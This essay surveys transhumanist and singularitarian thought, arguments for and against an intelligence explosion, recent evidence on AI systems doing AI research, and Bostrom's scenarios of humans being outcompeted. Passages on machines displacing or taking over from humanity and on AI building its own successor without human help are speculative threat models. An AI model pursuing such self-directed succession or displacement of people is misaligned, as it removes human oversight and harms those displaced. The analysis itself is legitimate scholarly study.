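# Superhuman Machine Intelligence and the Case for Protecting Humans from Being Outcompeted

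## What transhumanists and singularitarians believe

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Singularitarianism is the view that technology will probably create greater-than-human intelligence, and that people should act to bring this about and make it go well. Both movements took their modern form between the late 1980s and about 2005, largely on internet mailing lists, and many people belonged to both. Their members were among the first to treat the possibility that machines might outperform humans at everything as a practical matter. Some later asked how people could live in such a world without having to outcompete the machines.

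In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) traces the word "transhumanism" to a 1957 book by the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself. Huxley pictured "man remaining man", but the modern definition goes further. Max More (2001), who wrote it in 1990 and reprinted it in a lexicon of the movement's vocabulary, applied the word to philosophies that seek to use science and technology, guided by "life-promoting values", to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. In practice, most of the programme is closer to medicine than this definition suggests. The 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration, a one-page statement of principles, calls for individuals to have wide choice over techniques such as memory aids, life-extension therapies and reproductive technologies.

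The "singularity" in singularitarianism is the arrival of an intelligence greater than ours or, more loosely, the point after which change is too fast for anyone to foresee its results. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to spread the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

A person can be a transhumanist without being a singularitarian, and vice versa. Cryonics, for example, is the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Robert Ettinger, who proposed it in the early 1960s, reasoned that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures and that medicine keeps improving, so a frozen body could wait for doctors able to repair it. His argument does not require machines smarter than humans. Someone who signs a cryonics contract, takes a drug for her memory and hopes to live to 150 is a transhumanist even if she thinks no computer will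 ever match her. Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagree about whether a singularity is likely, and that their programme does not depend on one. Conversely, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), the singularitarian movement's manifesto, allows that a person can be blasé about technology and still be a full singularitarian.

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. An intellect of any makeup can meet this definition, and Vinge listed four routes to it, three of which start from people: a computer that "wakes up", a large network together with its users, an interface so close that person and machine form one intelligent whole, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge also separated "weak superhumanity",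 a mind like ours running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and he doubted that the first would amount to the second. A dog's mind running at enormous speed could go through a thousand years of a dog's life, perhaps without a single human insight.

An upload, or emulation, is a mind that runs on a computer as a detailed copy of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one. Bostrom describes the procedure in three steps:

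1. Scan a brain in fine detail, for instance by feeding thin slices of it to automated microscopes.
2. Reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, and combine it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves.
3. Run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

If this worked, memory and personality would carry over, and the upload could occupy a robot body or live in a virtual world. More lists the attractions as easier upgrading, self-modification and a backup copy in case of accident. Transhumanists disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether the person who was scanned would have survived. The answers matter less for competition, because an upload that does an accountant's work can take the accountant's job either way.

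### From Good to Kurzweil

The central idea is older than either movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though Bostrom dates it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good observed that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, after which culture could evolve independently of human biology.

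A community formed around such ideas in the same year, when More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, named after their metaphorical opposite of entropy. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and many people first encountered transhumanist views on its mailing list. The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians had their own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), and that they liked to adopt new names. More, for example, was born Max O'Connor. Their politics were libertarian, and their founding principles included "spontaneous order" until More replaced it with "open society". They were therefore unlikely to ask a government to shield anyone from competition.

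Transhumanist politics later broadened. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to include people of every political persuasion and to give the subject some academic respectability. James Hughes, a sociologist who became the association's secretary, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a "democratic transhumanism" in which government regulates new technologies for safety and makes sure the benefits reach more than a wealthy elite.

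Bostrom brought these worries into academic philosophy. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he ranked superintelligence high among its sources. His later book *Superintelligence* became the standard treatment. Miles Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a large popular audience with his bestseller *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would occur around 2045.

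### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an Extropian with an adopted name, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky, then an independent AI theorist, wanted to use the word for a movement instead. He recalled that when he decided to build the movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, quotes this recollection in its entry on the term.

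Yudkowsky redefined both parts of the word "singularitarian". He used "-arian" to mean an active advocate, as in "libertarian", and "Singularity" to mean the event itself rather than the idea of it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely by 2040 but does nothing to bring it about is a singularitarian by Plus's definition and not by Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also proposed a rough scale, on which helping when an opportunity turns up scores 25%, looking for opportunities scores 50%, and planning and creating them scores 80%.

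Activism is one of four principles that he treated as part of the definition. Another, "Singularity", concerns what a person expects the event to be, which could be anything from rapid economic growth that ends poverty to the conversion of the planet into computers. "Ultratechnology" requires the event to be natural and to have technological causes. He allowed religious motives as long as they stay out of the engineering, and said that anyone who really wants Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. "Globalism" requires a singularitarian to want the event for the whole human race. Five looser principles describe the community's usual opinions, including an aversion to suppressing anyone's technology and a refusal to recognise leaders.

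The activist meaning never fully took hold. Kurzweil used "singularitarian" for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life, a definition that requires thought but no action. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of a related discussion site, records a third use, for anyone who predicts a singularity, along with Yudkowsky's perhaps joking proposal that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a magazine article about an acronym critics use to group these beliefs with several others, also uses the predictive sense. It treats transhumanism as a belief about what people should do and singularitarianism as a belief about what will happen. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose writer has the word on his business card, uses it for a set of views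 about artificial general intelligence. Readers therefore have to check which sense a writer intends. The activist sense matters most for the question of protecting humans, because activists want the singularity to go well, while people who only predict it propose no course of action to debate.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to hasten the Singularity, but within eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence. In the revised *Principles* of April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical", but that matters now looked more complicated. He turned to the problem of building "Friendly AI", and later declared on his website that everything he had produced up to 2002 was "completely obsolete". The *Principles* are therefore good evidence of the movement's original aims,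 but not of its founder's later views.

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of AI safety research. In 2006 it and Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, although *The Singularity Wars* recounts that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil favoured different meanings of "singularity". The connection with the commercial laboratories is also well documented. In May 2025 *Wired* published an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, titled *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. That title exaggerates, since plenty of AI research owes nothing to either man, but a small circle of people who expected superintelligence did help to start both the effort to build it and the effort to make it safe.

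### Those who stay human

This literature combines hope with alarm. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and later added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He professed "rampant technological optimism" but admitted that he would sometimes prefer to view these events from a thousand years away. He also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite.

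The *Principles* contain the same tension. Under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth, in mind and in strength of personality, for every human being. He then described the most common way this hope might fail: the superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, and humans end up as "spare atoms". The principle of globalism prevents some humans from winning at the expense of the rest, but it doesn't protect humanity as a whole. It excludes anyone who wants to become the first upload and leave everybody else behind, but it requires only that a singularitarian share the fate of other people, whatever that fate is. Someone who expects the singularity to exterminate humanity can still qualify, provided he expects to die too. Yudkowsky even suggested that a singularity certain to kill everyone might be a goal for all of humanity to share, reasoning that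 dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age.

Transhumanists had to consider how enhanced and unenhanced people would live together, since some people will decline enhancement if it is a matter of individual choice. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted bloodshed, because "posthumans" would regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might strike first. They wanted inheritable genetic modification to be made a crime against humanity. Bostrom replied that transhumanists and their critics both regard murder and enslavement as atrocities, and that genetic therapy for health, memory or long life is unlikely to lead to them. He conceded more about machines, writing that creating, without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features, a single entity able to destroy the human race could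 count as a crime against humanity.

The exchange is about violence, and Bostrom's answer on that point is reasonable for gene therapy. But a person who is safe from attack can still be unable to earn a living because enhanced people, uploads or machines do everything she can do, better and for less. The right to refuse an enhancement does not protect her from that. Robin Hanson, a regular on the Extropian list, had by then begun to analyse what uploading would do in an unregulated economy, and Bostrom had followed with work on how competition could lead evolution towards a dystopia.

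Such a person needs protection from competition, or insulation, which is any arrangement that lets people keep their lives, resources or political say without having to outperform more capable agents. For example, a retired bus driver receives her state pension every month whether or not any bus company would still hire her, and it does not shrink when a faster driver or a self-driving bus arrives. Her vote is insulated too, since nobody tests her against cleverer voters before she casts it. A retraining course may make her a stronger competitor, but it does not protect her if she still loses.

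## The argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence

The case for protecting people from superior machines assumes that such machines will exist. The oldest argument that they will starts with Good's observation that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed could then design even better ones. Good concluded, in a passage that Vinge later quoted, that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve the design of machines and each improvement speeds up the next.

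"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine could be better than any engineer at designing machines, but each improvement could still be harder to make than the one before. Progress would continue without speeding up, and might slow down. The argument does not establish how much better each new machine would be or how long each round of design would take, and most of the later debate is about those two quantities.

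Vinge saw four different routes to superhuman intelligence, which gave him another reason to be confident that it would arrive. The routes are not fully independent, because he thought that all of them except biological improvement of the brain depended largely on better hardware. He extrapolated from the steady improvement of computers and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

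Vinge expected the change to be fast because thinking is faster than evolving. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at higher speed might leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge also described how the change could fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, performance would level off, and the world would have very powerful computers that never "woke up".

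### The argument in numbered premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises so that a sceptic would have to say which one is false. He distinguished three levels of machine. Human-level AI matches or beats the average person, and greater-than-human AI beats the cleverest person. Superintelligence, on his suggested standard, leads the cleverest person by at least as much as that person leads a mouse. Put in plain words, his argument runs:

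1. People will build human-level AI within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Greater-than-human AI will follow within decades of human-level AI, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Superintelligence will follow within decades of greater-than-human AI, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. Therefore superintelligence will arrive within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that destroys the laboratories, a law against the research, and a machine's decision not to build its own successor. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so if no human or machine can work out how to improve on a given system, one of the premises is false and the exception for defeaters does not apply. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were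 motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue or would stop others from continuing.

He gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey physical laws. If people learn to emulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour, they will have built human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The second argument is weaker, because evolution may have needed a great deal of luck or a history too complex to repeat.

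Some critics deny that a computer could ever do what a brain does. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replied that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, and that engineers might exploit the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block worry instead that a perfect imitation of a brain might have no mind. This objection doesn't affect the argument, because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, and a system that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. In 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he considered it more likely than not before 2100.

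Going beyond the human level requires what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody has found a way to improve the process so that it yields a generation of geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain is still an average brain, although its owners could run it faster or try to modify it. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so if they reach the human level, this premise looks secure. Rejecting it would mean believing that human intelligence happens to be the highest level possible, or the highest that humans can build.

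The last step is Good's argument with its hidden assumption made explicit. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: a designer that is more intelligent by some percentage can build a machine that is more intelligent by at least the same percentage. He regarded it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and arithmetic shows why. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines level off about 21% above the original designers.

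### A model of self-improvement

A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let *I* stand for intelligence, set it to 1 at the start, and let it grow at the rate

dI/dt = I^r

The exponent *r* measures the return on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. A system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast when r = 1, about 1.4 times as fast when r = 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast when r = 1.5. The solution is I = e^t for r = 1 and I = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)) for any other value.

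| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence at t = 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Intelligence at t = 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Intelligence at t = 2 | 4 | 7.4 | diverges |
| Time taken to reach 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

With r = 1.5 the formula becomes 1/(1 − t/2)², which grows without bound as t approaches 2. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, when energy, materials or the laws of physics set a limit.

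One unit of time here is how long the system would take to double its intelligence if it kept to its initial pace. If that is ten years, a thousandfold increase takes about 19 years with r = 1.5, about 69 years with r = 1, and more than six centuries with r = 0.5. The percentage growth rate keeps rising only if r is above 1. Someone who thinks r is 0.5 can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still expect machines to far surpass human intelligence, though people would have much more time to prepare.

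The dispute is largely over r. Yudkowsky similarly framed it as a question about growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment". The proportionality thesis by itself corresponds to r = 1 if each generation takes equally long to design the next. Faster hardware makes the curve steeper. In an example from Chalmers, each machine is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor and thinks twice as fast. The first design takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

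Whether intelligence accelerates depends on how it is measured. The r = 1 curve accelerates when intelligence is measured by *I*, but it is a straight line when intelligence is measured by the logarithm of *I*. Chalmers conceded that for any scale on which his argument works there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He asked only for a scale that fits our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent, but those judgements are a poor guide to machines. It is safer to ask how quickly particular abilities grow, and what people or machines can do with them.

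### Harder ideas and missing inputs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours. In the model's terms, he gives reasons to expect r to be low, or to fall as machines improve.

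Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, even though the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder for anyone to find.

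These facts are well established, but they don't show that progress must slow down. Chips kept improving on schedule because the industry put in far more labour and capital to make up for falling productivity. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, which is fair for an industry that relies on human researchers. In an intelligence explosion, however, machines do the research, and each improvement makes them more numerous or more capable. Progress accelerates if this research capacity grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

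The positive evidence for proportionality is weak as well. Chalmers suggested that Alan Turing had a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, and that this advantage led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it doesn't show what would happen in the fiftieth round of improvement. He also doubts that Turing's advantage was small. Both objections seem fair against a claim about every stage of a long process. Chalmers's fallback was that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

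Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described a clear example at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the constraint.

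The philosopher Magnus Vinding generalises the point by arguing that software is only one input among many. A brilliant program still needs chips, and Thorstad lists what it takes to make better ones, including mining, factories, specialised equipment and large amounts of energy. Improving the program does not make any of these a thousand times faster overnight. This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine redesigns itself over a weekend and becomes all-powerful, but a weaker objection to an acceleration that takes years, since the other inputs can grow as well.

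Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the two sides into one model. They call the state of the art in AI software "algorithmic efficiency", meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Their measure of feedback is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. With human labour and computing power held fixed, the elasticity of new discoveries to existing efficiency plays the same role as r. It is the sum of two parts:

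r = a + (b × c)

Here *a* is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips concerns *a*, which economists find to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI that does research adds *b* × *c* to *a*. If *a* were 0.5, *b* × *c* would have to be more than 0.5 for progress to accelerate by itself.

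In the model, missing inputs reduce *b* or *c*. AI researchers may run out of computing power for experiments or lack the judgement to choose good projects, and a shortage of training data may hold back the systems themselves. Cunningham and colleagues also show how a temporary spurt of progress could occur. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even if that one becomes free, training costs fall only by half. A better algorithm may also be useless without more hardware. In an extreme case they consider, capability stops rising once the algorithms have outpaced the available computing power.

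Money can ease some of these limits. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make AI more capable still. In principle, this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so, although Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. It would run only as fast as people or machines can build factories and power stations.

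The threat to humans does not depend on machine intelligence growing without limit. Thorstad notes that the best circuits already use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that heat and cost are further obstacles. These are good reasons to expect growth to end somewhere, but Chalmers saw little reason to think that evolution had brought human intelligence close to the limits of what physics allows.

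### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the assumption, made in the argument so far, that intelligence can go up or down like temperature. He argues that intelligence has no single scale, so there is no one level that a machine could pass to become "smarter than humans". A pocket calculator, for instance, multiplies far better than any mathematician but is worse than a toddler at finding a lost shoe.

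Thorstad shows how odd it can be to measure intelligence on a single scale. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. These ratings are logarithmic, though, so linear gains need not mean poor returns. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds rise exponentially. Such figures give little support to either side until someone specifies which measure matters and why.

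Chalmers showed that the argument does not need the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that can be used to create systems with more of that same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate, because people may build systems that program better than they do, and those systems may build even better programmers. The argument also requires that increases in this ability lead to increases in others. If skill at programming is correlated with skill at scientific reasoning, an explosion in programming ability will produce one in scientific ability. The correlations need to hold only for some type of system, not for every possible mind. They are more plausible for science than for wisdom or happiness.

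To outcompete people, a system would only have to be better at the tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, trade, persuasion and military planning, even if people remained better at others, such as writing poetry. Kelly may be right that "smarter than humans" has no single meaning, but people could still be outmatched.

The correlations still need evidence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop, so AI might keep getting better at improving AI with little effect on the rest of the economy. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. Progress could be slow in work where success is harder to verify. They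 add that narrow progress might also lead to broad progress, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make systems that learn new tasks from very little data.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI systems have improved so quickly that measuring them has become difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that systems now take only months to master tests meant to challenge them for years. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. The success rate was roughly 20% in 2024. Fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems had saturated the test.

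METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It calls this the system's "time horizon". It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that this was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A test that stops at about two working days cannot show whether progress beyond that point is speeding up, which limits its use in the debate over r.

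The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rapid but roughly constant rate. We cannot estimate r from this trend, because the model assumes that human labour and computing power stay fixed, and both have grown. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of the leading laboratories roughly doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025.

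More direct evidence comes from AI laboratories, though these companies are assessing their own products. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of the work. These findings are consistent, because if AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster.

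Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, in the sense that better AI would be enough to keep speeding it up without any growth in staff or computing power. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research effort is about 1.
- Capability rises steeply with efficiency. On their version of the Epoch scale, the elasticity is about 6.5.
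- The feedback loop therefore exceeds 1 if each extra index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

They then compared this threshold with experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff in a survey put the productivity gain from Claude at about fourfold. Over 16 index points, that is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain. The researchers consider the staff's estimate very likely too high, so the true figure may be below 9%. A twofold gain, the top of the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, would give only about 4%.

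This is the best available estimate of the feedback loop's strength, but it is rough. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for the most important number, which is how much extra research effort results from more capable AI. They also stress that this number is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's, Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. An average over the past eighteen months may therefore understate the loop's current strength.

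Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark was predicting a different event, so his forecast may be compatible with the lower ones. A laboratory could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find.

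## What being outcompeted means and whether selection would bring it about

Machines could surpass people at research, engineering and trade without harming anyone, so anyone making the case for protection needs to explain what people would lose. Bostrom (2004) pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that "outcompeted" has two meanings, which describe very different fates.

A group is outcompeted in the absolute sense when it loses resources to more efficient rivals until it can no longer survive. This usually happens when two species need the same food and one is better at getting it. A group is outcompeted in the relative sense when it survives, perhaps with growing wealth, but holds an ever smaller share of all resources. Suppose a bread factory opens near a village bakery. If the bakery loses its customers and closes, the factory has outcompeted it in the absolute sense. If the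 bakery's sales rise slightly every year while the factory comes to sell 95% of the bread in the county, the factory has outcompeted it only in the relative sense.

Neither outcome requires a violent takeover, in which machines kill people or seize what they own. People can be outcompeted even if every machine obeys the law and every sale is voluntary. Bostrom set sudden catastrophes aside and looked at worlds that end "not with a bang but a whimper". But he doubted that a dwindling minority could stop much stronger rivals from eventually taking its property, so being outcompeted could still lead to a takeover.

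### A shrinking share of growing wealth

Some invented figures show how people could grow richer and still fall behind. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and machine-run firms own the other 1%. After inflation, people's wealth grows by 2% a year and the firms' wealth by 10%. After *t* years, people's share is

(99 × 1.02^t) / (99 × 1.02^t + 1.10^t)

| Years | People's wealth compared with the start | People's share of all wealth |
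|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1.8 times | 91% |
| 61 | 3.3 times | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 times | 5% |
| 200 | 52 times | 0.003% |

Anyone who looked only at living standards would see two centuries of uninterrupted progress. The firms' small starting share makes little difference. If they had started with 0.1% of all wealth instead of 1%, the shares would have taken only about 30 more years to become equal.

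The growth rates could not last forever, since after 200 years the firms would be about 190 million times their original size. The example also treats people and firms as separate owners, although people who held shares in the firms would earn 10% too. And it assumes that the things people need don't become more expensive. Total wealth grows to 145 times its original level in 100 years, and if the price of land rose at the same rate, a person who was 7.2 times richer could afford only a twentieth as much land as before. She might not mind if she already owned her home, but a tenant could end up with nowhere to live. When something is in fixed supply, a relative loss of wealth can therefore leave people worse off in absolute terms.

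If prices stay affordable and everyone has what they need, it is less obvious what people have lost. Bostrom's answer is the opportunity to put resources to better use. He used the name "eudaemonic agents" for conscious agents that spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as love, play and art. Most people qualify, and so would an upload that played music for pleasure. Bostrom argued that even if the number of such agents never fell, the outcome would be a disaster, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served more meaningful purposes.

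This answer depends on what would have happened without the machines. Suppose people's wealth would have grown by only 1% a year without the firms. After a century, people would have been 2.7 times as rich as at the start instead of 7.2 times, so the firms would have made them better off while cutting their share to 5%. Bostrom accepted this possibility, writing that robots that own property and feel nothing could be beneficial on balance if they increased total resources. His complaint is stronger for resources that already exist and have no owner, such as those in space, because strict property laws would protect only what people already have, and the more efficient agents would reach unclaimed territory first.

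It also depends on how much one cares about lives that never begin, because most of the beings who might have used those resources would have lived in the future. Someone who cares mainly about how well actual people live may see nothing wrong with everyone becoming seven times richer. Bostrom described the goal as maximising the resources of eudaemonic agents, or "at any rate" keeping those resources from falling to zero. The people in the example may well fall short of the maximum, but they have far more than zero.

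A falling share of wealth can be dangerous even for people who want no more than they have. Wealth pays for lawyers, lobbyists and guards, and Bostrom warned that powerful rivals could influence governments to pass unfair laws. People with 5% of all wealth would find that influence harder to resist than people with 99%.

Even open conflict might not wipe out the weaker side. Bostrom noted that intelligent agents, unlike competing plants, can form alliances with members of the other group. If agents could prove that their commitments were permanent, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning coalition and be guaranteed safety. He considered this a harmful and risky route to peace, and it would not protect those who joined the losing side.

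### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom called the hope that evolution will preserve the things we value, since it produced them, the Panglossian view. The name refers to Dr Pangloss, who insists in Voltaire's *Candide* that all is for the best. Supporters of this view point out that evolution and culture have led to more complex, conscious and cooperative beings, and they expect the trend to continue.

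Bostrom replied that the trend may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, intelligent observers would exist only on the others, and all of them would look back on an unbroken record of success. We can therefore infer little from our own record about whether success was likely. Even if it was likely, the conditions that produced it could change, and Bostrom devoted most of his paper to this possibility. He saw no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution would lead somewhere terrible by default, and he wanted to replace confidence with agnosticism.

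His first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", goes like this:

1. People upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Researchers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the ability to do arithmetic, and connect them to other minds.
3. Parts that follow a common standard work with more partners, so they are more productive and spread.
4. Uploads stop using their own abilities and rent better ones. An upload might hire one module to do its accounts, another to speak for it and a third to decide how it should live.
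5. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves become like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy with nobody conscious in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom, who feared this outcome, compared the members of such an economy to corporations, which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. He did not object to machines as such, because he saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

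The weakest step is the fourth, because mental abilities may work well only in combination. An arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the part of the mind that makes decisions. In that case, something like a whole human mind would remain the most efficient unit. Economists similarly argue that firms exist because finding and supervising contractors can cost more than doing the work in-house. Bostrom mentioned this possibility, but he suspected that human-like minds may be efficient only because of the limits of human neurons. The scenario also requires the winning combinations of modules to lack consciousness, which he presented as possible without trying to show that it was likely.

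In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness survives but most of what makes it worth having disappears. Humour, friendship, sport and art were useful to our ancestors but may not be in a future economy. The most successful worker might be one that toils without a break to improve the "eighth decimal" of some measure of output.

Such workers could spread quickly among uploads. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes an employer who saves a copy of a worker at her most alert, runs a fresh copy for each short task, and deletes it afterward. This might multiply her output several times. Most people would refuse these terms, but a few might accept, for example because they regard other copies as themselves. In a perfectly competitive market, uploads would earn just enough to pay for the computers they run on. Even a modest advantage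 would then let the willing workers outbid the others for computing power, and uploads who lived on their wages and refused to be deleted could no longer afford to keep running.

### Why present comfort may not last

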